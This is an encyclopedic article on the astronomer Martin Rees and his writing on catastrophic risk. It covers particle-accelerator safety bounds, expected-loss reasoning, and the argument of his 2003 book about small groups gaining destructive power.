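# Martin Rees on catastrophic technological risk

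## Who Martin Rees is and which risks he writes about

Martin Rees, Baron Rees of Ludlow, is a British cosmologist and astrophysicist who has warned since the early 2000s that new technology could wreck civilisation within the century. He was Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and President of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010. He has sat in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, since 2005.

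Most of his warnings concern technologies that let a few people do harm on a scale that once took an army or a state. In biology he warns of both "bioterror", mass harm from an agent that someone releases on purpose, and "bioerror", the same harm by accident. He also writes about artificial intelligence, nuclear war, cyberattacks, and breakdowns in the networks that carry electricity, food and money. He covers slower damage too, such as what a large and demanding population does to the climate and other species. In an article collected under The Spectator's *Martin Rees*, he complains that he has become "typecast as a doomster" for predicting a bumpy ride.

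### Scientific work

Rees was born in York in 1942 and grew up in rural Shropshire, where his parents founded a boarding school. He read mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, and completed his doctorate in 1967 under the cosmologist Dennis Sciama. The first evidence for the Big Bang and black holes was coming in when he started, and he told Roderick Easdale in *The Astronomer Royal interview* that "the old guys had no advantage".

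His early work dealt largely with quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. Their distribution was evidence against the steady state theory, which holds that the universe has always looked much as it does now. He was one of the first to propose that enormous black holes power quasars. Gas heats up as it falls towards the hole and radiates before it disappears. He also explained why some of the matter that quasars throw out seems to move faster than light. A blob of gas travelling almost straight towards Earth at nearly the speed of light stays close behind the light it gave off earlier. Light that left it years apart can then arrive within months, so the blob seems to cross the sky faster than it really does. Since the 1990s he has worked with Péter Mészáros on gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of very energetic radiation from distant galaxies, and he has studied how the first stars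 ended the "dark ages" of the early universe. His Cambridge profile, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Lord Martin Rees*, lists his current research as high energy astrophysics and cosmic structure formation (how matter gathered into galaxies and clusters). He has published more than 500 papers, and his prizes include the Crafoord Prize (2005), the Royal Society's Copley Medal (2023) and the Wolf Prize in Physics (2024).

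Rees's research in astronomy does not cover viruses, computers or public safety. The part closest to his writing on risk is probably anthropic reasoning, which has interested him since the 1970s. This is reasoning about what observers can infer from their own existence, given that nobody could observe a universe, or a history, in which observers could not exist.

### Offices

His main posts, most of which appear on UK Parliament's *Experience* page for him, are these:

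- 1972–2009: professor, first at Sussex and then at Cambridge, where he directed the Institute of Astronomy for ten years
- 1992–1994: President of the Royal Astronomical Society
- 1995–2025: Astronomer Royal
- 2004–2012: Master (head) of Trinity College, Cambridge
- 2005–2010: President of the Royal Society
- 2005 to the present: life peer in the House of Lords

Astronomer Royal was a government job for about three centuries, but the title is now honorary. Charles II created the post in 1675, together with the Royal Observatory at Greenwich, because British ships needed to find their longitude when out of sight of land. The holder ran the Observatory. Royal Museums Greenwich, in *Astronomer Royal*, date the change to an honorary title to 1972; Easdale puts it earlier, in the years after the late 1950s when Greenwich became a museum. On either date, the title had been honorary for decades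 when Rees received it.

The Astronomer Royal now has few duties. According to the British government's press release *First woman appointed as new Astronomer Royal* (2025), the post goes to a prominent astronomer who is expected to advise the monarch on astronomical matters. *Congratulations Professor Michele Dougherty* (Astronomy Now, 2025) adds the task of promoting astronomy to the public. The post comes with no staff or income. "I could carry on doing the job posthumously so exiguous are the duties", Rees told Easdale. The duties do not cover technology or national emergencies, so Rees warned about engineered viruses as a private scientist with a famous title. He also likes to recall that an earlier Astronomer Royal dismissed space travel as "utter bilge".

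Rees retired as Astronomer Royal in 2025. On 30 July that year, the government announced that the King had approved Michele Dougherty, a space physicist at Imperial College London, to succeed Rees. She is the sixteenth Astronomer Royal and the first woman to hold the post. She led the magnetometer team on the Cassini-Huygens mission to Saturn (*Astronomer Royal*, 2025).

Rees became a Fellow of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of science, in 1979 and its President on 1 December 2005. According to the Science Museum Group's *Royal Society*, the Society has had some 8,000 Fellows since the seventeenth century, including Newton and Darwin. Under the current statutes of the Royal Society (2025), the President normally serves five years, chairs the Council of 20 to 24 members who govern the Society as its trustees, and presides when the Fellows meet to elect new members.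 The Council decides by simple majority, with a casting vote for the chair, and must approve any policy document before the Society issues it. Rees served under earlier statutes. If those were similar, the presidency gave him a large platform and some influence over the agenda, but he could not by himself commit the Society to his view of the century's dangers.

Rees sits in Parliament as a life peer, which means he holds a title and a place in the House of Lords for life, but neither can be inherited. Members examine the work of government and check and change bills before they become law, as the House of Lords' *People and Membership* (2021) explains. The monarch appoints life peers on the Prime Minister's advice, but an independent Appointments Commission recommends some members without a party role, looking for significant achievement and independence of any party. Rees was one of five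 people the Commission recommended in 2005, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sir Martin Rees appointed to Lords*. The Gazette (2005), the official journal of record, dates his barony to 6 September, and TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Rees of Ludlow* dates his entry to the House to 18 October.

He sits as a crossbencher, a member of the Lords who belongs to no party. The term describes his conduct in the chamber better than his sympathies, which are closer to Labour. Easdale, who interviewed him when he was 75, describes him as a member of the Labour Party, and Rees called himself "disenfranchised Old Labour" in the same conversation. He last campaigned at an election in 1992 and thinks he can no longer do so.

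As a crossbencher, Rees can question ministers, speak in debates, propose amendments and serve on committees, but he runs no department and cannot compel ministers to act. UK Parliament's *Lord Rees of Ludlow* lists two terms on the Science and Technology Committee (2010 to 2015 and 2022 to 2025), a sub-committee on university science teaching, four years on a sub-committee on the European single market, and a little over a year on the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee. Only the last of these focused entirely on extreme risks.

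### Three kinds of risk

Writers on this subject use several terms for very bad outcomes, and readers who run them together will misread Rees in particular.

An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The risk of a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count, even if the tyranny killed few people while taking power.

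A **global catastrophic risk** is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. A **civilisational setback** is the collapse or severe decline of present civilisation, which people may survive.

A hypothetical pandemic shows the difference between a global catastrophe, a civilisational setback, extinction and an existential catastrophe. It kills about seven in every eight people and leaves a billion alive, mostly farming. Industrial society ends because too few trained workers remain to run power stations, ports, refineries and hospitals. This is a global catastrophe by any definition and a civilisational setback, but it is far from extinction, since roughly a billion people were alive in 1800. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors and their descendants can rebuild, which nobody could know in the first decades. It is not one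 if they rebuild within a few centuries, but it is if they never can, perhaps because earlier generations have already dug up the coal and ores that were easy to reach.

The distinction matters morally much more to some authors than to others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave existential risk its standard definition, ranks it far above every other kind of disaster because it would wipe out all later generations as well as the present one. He wrote that, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and plagues so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Critics within the field reply that such a high threshold draws attention away from genocide and other mass suffering. A reader can take Rees's warnings seriously without settling that dispute, since the collapse of civilisation would be a disaster for those alive at the time, whatever value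 one places on the distant future.

Rees's best-known estimate, from his 2003 book, is even odds of a civilisational setback before the end of the century. Some popular summaries report this as an even chance of human extinction, which is a much stronger claim.

### Earlier writers

Scientists had warned of man-made catastrophe since the first nuclear weapons. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which later introduced the Doomsday Clock, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger nuclear war posed to humanity. Literature that treats nuclear war as one of several catastrophic risks is more recent, and three such works came out shortly before Rees's first book on the subject.

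John Leslie, a philosopher in Canada, published *The End of the World* in 1996. He examined the possible causes of extinction, including high-energy physics experiments, and put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 30 per cent. He also defended the "doomsday argument", an anthropic argument that the physicist Brandon Carter had devised. It starts from a person's place in the order of all human births. People alive today would be surprisingly early in that order if humanity lasted for millions of years and numbered many trillions, but their place would be ordinary if humanity ended soon. Leslie concluded that everyone should think an early end more likely than the known dangers alone would suggest. Many philosophers reject the step of treating oneself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live.

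Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons because they do not need rare materials or large plants, so knowledge alone might be enough to misuse them, and because their products might copy themselves. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Of the three authors, Joy is the closest to Rees in subject, because he too considered what individuals and small groups would be able to do.

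Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks" followed in 2002. Besides defining existential risks, it sorted them into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, whether accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops much further. "Shrieks" and "whimpers" are futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow part of what was possible, or loses what made it worth having. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective judgement. Later accounts of the field usually treat this paper as its starting point.

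### Books and public roles on risk

- 1983: "How Stable Is Our Vacuum?", a paper in *Nature* with the astrophysicist Piet Hut
- 2003: *Our Final Century*, which appeared in the United States as *Our Final Hour*
- 2007: Gifford Lectures at the University of St Andrews, on twenty-first-century science and its "terrestrial challenges"
- 2010: Reith Lectures for the BBC, which he published in 2011 as *From Here to Infinity*
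- 2012: co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge
- 2015: co-author of the report that launched the Global Apollo Programme, a plan for publicly funded research into cheap carbon-free electricity
- 2018: *On the Future*
- October 2020 to November 2021: member of the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee
- 2022: *If Science Is to Save Us*

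## Risk calculations for particle accelerators, from 1983

Rees first wrote about man-made catastrophe in 1983, twenty years before his book on the subject. He and Piet Hut asked whether a particle accelerator could destroy the universe. Accelerators smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, which concentrates a great deal of energy in a tiny space. Each new machine reaches higher energies than the last, so we can't tell whether it is safe from the safety record of older ones. Hut and Rees therefore looked at cosmic rays, fast particles that cross space and sometimes collide. This is the one part of the subject where Rees's own field, astrophysics, applied directly.

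### Vacuum decay

Physicists think of empty space as having a structure that might exist in several states, as water can be liquid or ice. Only the state with the lowest energy is fully stable, and nobody knows whether our space is in that state. It may instead be "metastable", meaning that it would stay as it is unless something disturbed it enough to push it into a state with lower energy.

Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, described how such a vacuum could fail. Space might have become stuck in a higher-energy state as the early universe cooled, as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. A bubble of the lower-energy vacuum could then form inside it. Converting the space inside the bubble releases energy, but forming its wall takes energy. Volume grows faster than surface area, so a very small bubble collapses, while one above a critical size releases more energy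 as it grows than its expanding wall requires, and so keeps growing. It would expand at close to the speed of light. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that the particles that make up all known matter would change their properties inside the bubble.

A bubble could also form without any push, through quantum tunnelling, but our vacuum has lasted about ten billion years, so this is unlikely to happen soon. Hut and Rees wanted to know whether an accelerator could supply the push. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to the literature on the far future of the universe, credits them with the first mention of that possibility. They answered it in three steps:

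1. A bubble that started anywhere in our "past light cone" would have reached us by now. The past light cone is the region of space and time from which light has had time to arrive.
2. Cosmic rays have collided with each other about 100,000 times in that region at energies of 10¹¹ GeV or more. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, roughly the energy locked up in the mass of one proton.)
3. Our vacuum is still here, so none of those collisions destroyed it. Weaker collisions in an accelerator should therefore be safe too.

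The 10¹¹ GeV figure is the energy available in the collision. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary particle in the atmosphere, most of its energy carries the debris forward, and Hut puts the usable part at no more than a million GeV. Two cosmic rays that collide head-on lose far less energy this way. Laboratory collisions barely exceeded 1,000 GeV when Hut wrote his account, so the strongest natural collisions were about 100 million times as energetic. Hut and Rees called the chance that an accelerator would trigger decay "completely negligible".

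A hundred thousand collisions is far fewer than the billions an accelerator produces, but cosmic rays are much more common at lower energies, so the natural count at energies a machine can reach is enormous. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, published in its final form in 2000, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues updated the count for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. They found about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei in our past light cone, against some 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC over ten years. The ratio gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance of vacuum decay. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and the bound for gold is a weaker 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Jaffe and colleagues credit the original heavy-nucleus estimate to Hut and Rees together, though Hut says he made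 that extension himself in a 1984 paper.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) applied the same reasoning to CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) supports that reasoning for collisions between a few particles, which have happened in nature at ultra-high energies. But triggering vacuum decay at an appreciable rate would take a collision of many ultra-energetic particles at once, which has never happened. The argument would therefore not cover a future machine that could focus many such particles on one point.

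### Strange matter at Brookhaven

Public worry about RHIC began in 1999. *Scientific American* ran an article on the collider in March, and many anxious readers wrote letters, according to the magazine's *The Safety of Strangelets*. In July it printed one about miniature black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied and raised another possibility, lumps of "strange matter". He thought a disaster "not plausible", but his comments set off a surge of media inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the disaster scenarios.

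Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Quarks of one kind cannot share the same state, so packing many together forces some into high-energy states. Adding a third kind, the strange quark, would provide more low-energy states. Matter made of all three might therefore be more stable than ordinary nuclei, even though strange quarks are heavier. Physicists call a small lump of it a strangelet.

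A strangelet with positive charge would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in. A negative one would attract a nucleus and absorb it, then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and the process would repeat. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) write that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram. It might then consume the planet and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.

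Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions that would all have to hold:

- Strange matter must be stable in bulk. Searches had found no sign of it anywhere.
- Very small lumps must also last long enough to do harm, although surface effects should make small lumps unstable.
- A collider must be able to make them. Strangelets are cold and dense while the collisions are extremely hot, so this would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.
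- The stable form must carry negative charge, when theory strongly favours positive.

They thought this was enough to rule out danger. Both groups still looked for evidence in nature, as Hut and Rees had done. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon for billions of years, causing about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei without turning it into strange matter. Dar and colleagues saw a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray strikes the stationary Moon, the collision products fly forward at high speed, and a fast strangelet would probably break up against the next nuclei it met. In RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive.

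They therefore counted the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the gas between the stars until a new star swept it up. It would then convert the star into strange matter, releasing at least as much energy as a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and at most a fraction of those could be stars converted in this way. This limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At RHIC's 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 1 in 50 million over its planned ten years.

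Jaffe and colleagues reported that other critics had pointed out a gap in this argument too. A strangelet might live long enough to do damage on Earth but decay in space long before a star could form around it. The Brookhaven reviewers conceded that observation alone gives no fully satisfactory limit if one makes the worst assumption at every point. They relied on theory instead, and added that a gap in the astronomical argument does not make strangelets more likely.

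The bounds vary enormously with the assumptions. The last column below multiplies each one by a world population of six billion.

| Evidence and assumption | Bound over ten years of RHIC | Deaths if the risk equalled the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron nuclei, at the energy of an older accelerator (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernova rate (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
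| Moon: gold striking iron, at the older accelerator's energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

### The expected loss

Rees discusses the example of 120 expected deaths. Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, so a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people gives 120. In practice, the collider would kill either everyone or no one. The 1 in 50 million is an upper bound, and the true risk may well be zero. But anyone who offers the bound as sufficient reassurance on its own has to be willing to accept a risk of that size.

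The sum appears in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), in which the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thanks Rees, among many others, for discussion or correspondence. Kent argues that a small chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number, because reasonable people are averse to risk. He doubts that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, who derived the supernova bound with two colleagues, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Most people do ignore a risk of 1 in 50 million in their own lives, and Kent compares it to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But a collider would impose that risk on everybody at once, and all the deaths would come together.

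Rees asked who may accept such a risk for everyone. A mountaineer accepts a danger for herself, but when physicists run a collider to gain knowledge, the risk also falls on everyone else alive, most of whom have never heard of the machine, and on future generations, who cannot be asked. The scientists whom laboratories consult have no special authority to settle this, even if they get the physics right. Kent cites a precedent from the 1940s, when Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. No calculation supported that figure, and nobody outside the project had a say in it.

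The reviewers' choice of words strengthened the case for outside scrutiny. In their first version, Busza and his co-authors said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, records that they withdrew such remarks after criticism and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the American government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again.

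Rees returned to accelerators in *On the Future* (2018), noting that some physicists had raised the possibility of experiments that might "destroy the Earth or even the entire universe". *This astronomer fears a physics experiment could swallow up the entire universe* (Powell, 2018), an article prompted by the book, called this a dark warning. The headline is hard to reconcile with the 1983 paper, in which Rees found the danger to the universe negligible.

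### How low a bound must be

Kent tried to work out an acceptable level of risk. To keep the expected deaths well below one, the chance of catastrophe must be well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Three of the four bounds in the table are far too weak to meet this standard, and the strongest meets it only if a one-in-eight chance of causing a single death counts as negligible.

He then compared the collider with British rules for storing radioactive waste. Under these rules, operators were expected to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling from about five deaths to six billion gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations lowers it much further. If ten billion people lived at any one time for the next billion years, each for a century, the destruction of the Earth would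 mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the present population. The limit would then be about 10⁻²² a year.

Kent admits that the last step is controversial, because it is unclear who suffers the loss if future people never exist. A more practical objection is that experiments also bring benefits, possibly including discoveries that save many lives. Kent partly accepts this, but replies that benefits would only justify taking the risk, whereas the laboratories had claimed that the risk was negligible. Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, perhaps one in a billion a year. Kent is unpersuaded, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

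### What survival can prove

The argument from cosmic rays has a different weakness. Hut and Rees reasoned that the vacuum must be robust because it has survived so many collisions, but nobody could observe a vacuum that had decayed. This bias, which arises because only survivors can examine the record, is called an observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) give an extreme case in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, observers in any region that had escaped would see an unbroken record of survival, as we do.

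The problem is less serious for strange matter than for vacuum decay, because we could survive the destruction of another planet and see the result. We could not see vacuum decay elsewhere and survive, because the bubble would arrive together with the first light from it.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that this bias would not distort. If catastrophes were frequent, they argued, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster had time to reach their region. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by the chance that a region would last until then, which falls exponentially with time. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that catastrophes come no more often than about once in a billion years, because observers would otherwise be very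 unlikely to live on a planet that formed as late as ours. They combined this limit with the Brookhaven review's estimate that nature produces dangerous events at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator, which gave a corrected bound on the accelerator risk of 10⁻¹² a year.

Kent says in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the derivation contains a fundamental error, because an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet. If disasters strike only existing planets, and at a constant rate, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive its first few billion years, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the rate. This objection seems right for most of the disasters on Tegmark and Bostrom's list. It is much weaker for vacuum decay, the case that most needed the correction, because a bubble that passed through before the Earth formed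 would have prevented it from forming. Kent does not include vacuum decay among his counterexamples.

Kent also questions the factor of a thousand, which falls to ten under the Brookhaven authors' most cautious assumptions, and he denies that an annual risk of 10⁻¹² is reassuring. That risk amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year if only present lives are counted, and 100,000 a year with his figure of 10¹⁷ future lives.

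### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

All these bounds assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what happens to a very small probability once that assumption is open to doubt. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

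where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose that figure is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

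A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. Serious physicists have also been badly wrong when the stakes were high. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The supernova bound for RHIC takes about 30 steps, and an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance that at least one step is wrong. RHIC had already run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect.

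The same reasoning undercuts claims of extreme certainty. At an Oxford conference, Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the main study of black holes at the LHC, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a number can describe the risk if the physics is right, but the total risk includes the chance that the argument is wrong, and no human argument is reliable enough to make that chance so small.

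The formula does not show that colliders are dangerous, because the result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. Jaffe and colleagues remarked that even if the astronomical argument had holes, all four conditions for a dangerous strangelet would still have to hold. That is a good reason to make P(X | not A) very small, though it relies on theory that could also be mistaken. Ord and colleagues wanted someone to argue explicitly for a low value. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw in the argument were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent.

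Independent arguments reduce the problem, because the danger is real only if all of them fail. The LHC black hole study first argues that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and any danger from charged black holes would already have shown up in those made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

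Some critics worried that the reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nothing links the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out.

### Technologies without a natural precedent

The cosmic-ray method works because similar collisions have already happened in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom warn that their bound does not cover disasters that become possible only after people develop a technology, and they name nuclear war, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology. Past epidemics are a partial precedent for engineered microorganisms, but they do not set an upper limit on the harm a skilfully designed one could do. Human choices also matter much more with an engineered virus, because the risk depends on how many people can make one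 and what they want. Gold nuclei collide in the same way whoever runs the accelerator, and the director of one laboratory could commission a review before switching it on.

Expected loss still applies, and so does the question of who may accept a risk for everyone. Correcting for flawed arguments matters less where the estimated risk is already high. The correction can multiply a one-in-a-billion estimate by a thousand, but Ord and colleagues note that it might raise a 10 per cent estimate only to 10.001 per cent.

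The harder problem is finding a probability to begin with. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this problem for artificial intelligence, using the example of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on. Decisions about risk often rest on rough and disputed expert judgement, and doing nothing is also a choice. The paper also rejects the complaint that such reasoning lets absurdly small probabilities dictate policy, because the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is a fair defence of acting on rough numbers, but it does not make them more accurate. Rees had no equivalent of the cosmic-ray count for engineered disease, and the odds he published in 2003 rest on judgement.

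## The argument of Our Final Century, 2003

Rees's first book on catastrophic risk came out in spring 2003, as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. It grew out of talks he had given for years on arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists. He said in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that he was no expert in many of the sciences involved and had tried to quote people who were. Collider experiments take up only a small part of the book. Most of it concerns dangers without a natural precedent, for which he had to argue from what people would soon be able to do.

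The chapters are loosely connected essays, but one argument runs through them:

1. New technology, above all in biology and computing, gives individuals and small groups a destructive power that only states used to have.
2. Some of these people will misuse it, and others will make mistakes that do just as much harm.
3. Travel, trade, shared networks and the news media carry the damage far from where it starts.
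4. No government can detect every plot or prevent every accident, and nobody can ask everyone at risk for consent.
5. Older dangers such as nuclear war remain, so the new ones come on top of them.

Rees concludes that "humanity is more at risk than at any earlier phase in its history". His premises give good reason to expect the danger from small groups to grow, but they do not show how large it is. Most of the disagreement about the book is over the size of that danger.

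### Power in fewer hands

Only a handful of people could have started a nuclear war in the twentieth century, and each of them had a country to lose. If deterrence worked, it was because each side knew who would attack it and wanted to survive. It cannot deter a lone fanatic who is ready to die, or prevent a technician's mistake.

In a 2003 article for *Times Higher Education*, Rees imagined a doomsday machine with millions of independent fingers on the button, so that one person's error would be enough to set it off. He doubted that such a world would ever exist, because it might be too unstable to arise. But he expected millions of people to become able to cause as much harm as the worst terrorist attacks of the time. The media would amplify each attack, everyone would know that nobody could prevent the next, and society might then "corrode" and regress.

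One of the book's routes to collapse is therefore a series of smaller shocks, which is probably the weakest step in the argument. Germany and Japan lost millions of people and much of their cities in the Second World War, and both were rich again within a generation. Unending attacks might damage trust more than a war does, but no modern society has yet broken down this way.

Biology worried Rees most. One person with a knife can usually kill only a few people, and one with a gun or a vehicle perhaps dozens, according to Vector's *Lone wolf bioterrorists and the trajectory of apocalyptic narratives* (2017). An engineered virus has no such limit, because it spreads by itself. King (2003), in *Worst possible scenarios*, retells Rees's example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members looked for the Ebola virus in Africa in the 1990s without finding it. According to Rees, ten years later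 they could have made it in a home laboratory from DNA and other ingredients bought over the internet.

Rees seems to have been right about the direction of the threat but to have expected it too early. Instructions and ingredients are not enough to produce a working weapon. Aum had trained chemists and plenty of money, yet its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed about a dozen people. According to The Spectator's *Will any lone fanatic soon be capable of bioterrorism?* (2026), the journalist Annie Jacobsen still thinks biological weapons require resources beyond an amateur's reach, though she warns that the margin of safety is shrinking fast. Its reviewer recalls a Downing Street meeting in 2020 at which experts dismissed the idea of a small group making a cheap engineered pathogen as essentially science fiction.

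Oliver Morton, who reviewed the book for *The Guardian*, objected that defences evolve along with threats. The methods that let one person build a virus also let others identify it, test for it and design a vaccine, and governments have far more money than a cult. But a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, while a virus that spreads easily can cross the world in weeks.

### A worked illustration

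The illustrative numbers below make Rees's reasoning about a few bad actors easier to judge. They do not come from Rees, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that 1,000 people are able to make and release a catastrophic pathogen, and that their number doubles every decade for 50 years. Suppose also that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, on purpose or by accident. The total exposure, in person-years, is

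10 × (1,000 + 2,000 + 4,000 + 8,000 + 16,000) = 310,000

Multiplying by one in a million gives 0.31 expected releases. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−0.31) ≈ 27 per cent

More than half of the expected releases fall in the last decade. The risk per person is tiny, but the risk to the world has become substantial, mostly because the number of people has grown. Other assumptions give very different results.

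| Assumption | Expected releases in 50 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.31 | 27% |
| Number of capable people stays at 1,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Releases come in linked batches of ten | 0.31 | 3% |
| Chance per person is the same for all but uncertain | 0.31 | 12% |
| Defences halve the chance per person every 20 years | 0.11 | 11% |
| Defences halve it every ten years | 0.05 | 5% |
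| Chance per person is ten times higher | 3.1 | 95% |

Two of these rows concern dependence between cases. If ten members of a cult always act together, the expected number of releases stays the same, but they happen in fewer and worse episodes. The row on uncertainty assumes a 90 per cent chance that the true rate is one in ten million and a 10 per cent chance that it is about nine in a million. The average is still one in a million, but most of the danger comes from the less likely case. Copycats would add releases after the first without making the first more likely.

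The rows on defences quantify Morton's objection. If defences improve as fast as the number of capable people grows, they cancel that growth completely. If they improve half as fast, they still remove more than half of the risk. For the danger to keep rising as Rees expected, attackers' capacity to do harm must grow faster than defences improve.

The last row matters most, because nobody knows the chance per person. Sceptics point to the record of past attacks. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, noted in a later review essay that bioterrorism had killed no American citizens in the twentieth century and five so far in the twenty-first. This is a good reason to doubt that attacks are common, but weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If 1,000 people had been capable of causing a catastrophe for 20 years, and the true rate were a hundred times higher than in the starting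 case, there would still be a 14 per cent chance that no catastrophe had happened.

### Error, global links and detection

Rees gives accidents as much weight as attacks. Careful researchers far outnumber terrorists, so even a low accident rate among researchers could cause more total harm than terrorism. He warns that a dangerous pathogen might escape, or a software error might do great damage, even at a well-regulated institution. Checking people's motives before hiring them would not prevent such accidents.

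In *End of the world?*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, the physicist Robert Park uses the blackout of 14 August 2003 to illustrate how damage spreads. A fairly small disturbance in Ohio ran through the power grid and cut off electricity to much of the north-eastern United States and parts of Canada. Water pumps, trains and telephones need electricity, so such a breakdown can become a cascading failure, in which one network brings down others that depend on it. Global links also carry warnings, medicines and spare parts, so their effect depends on whether the harm or the help moves faster.

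A lone attacker may buy ordinary laboratory supplies and tell nobody, which leaves the police with little to intercept. A security service that stopped 99 plots in every 100 would still miss ten in a thousand. As with colliders, consent is incomplete because a laboratory that handles a dangerous virus puts at risk people who have never heard of it.

### Older and more speculative dangers

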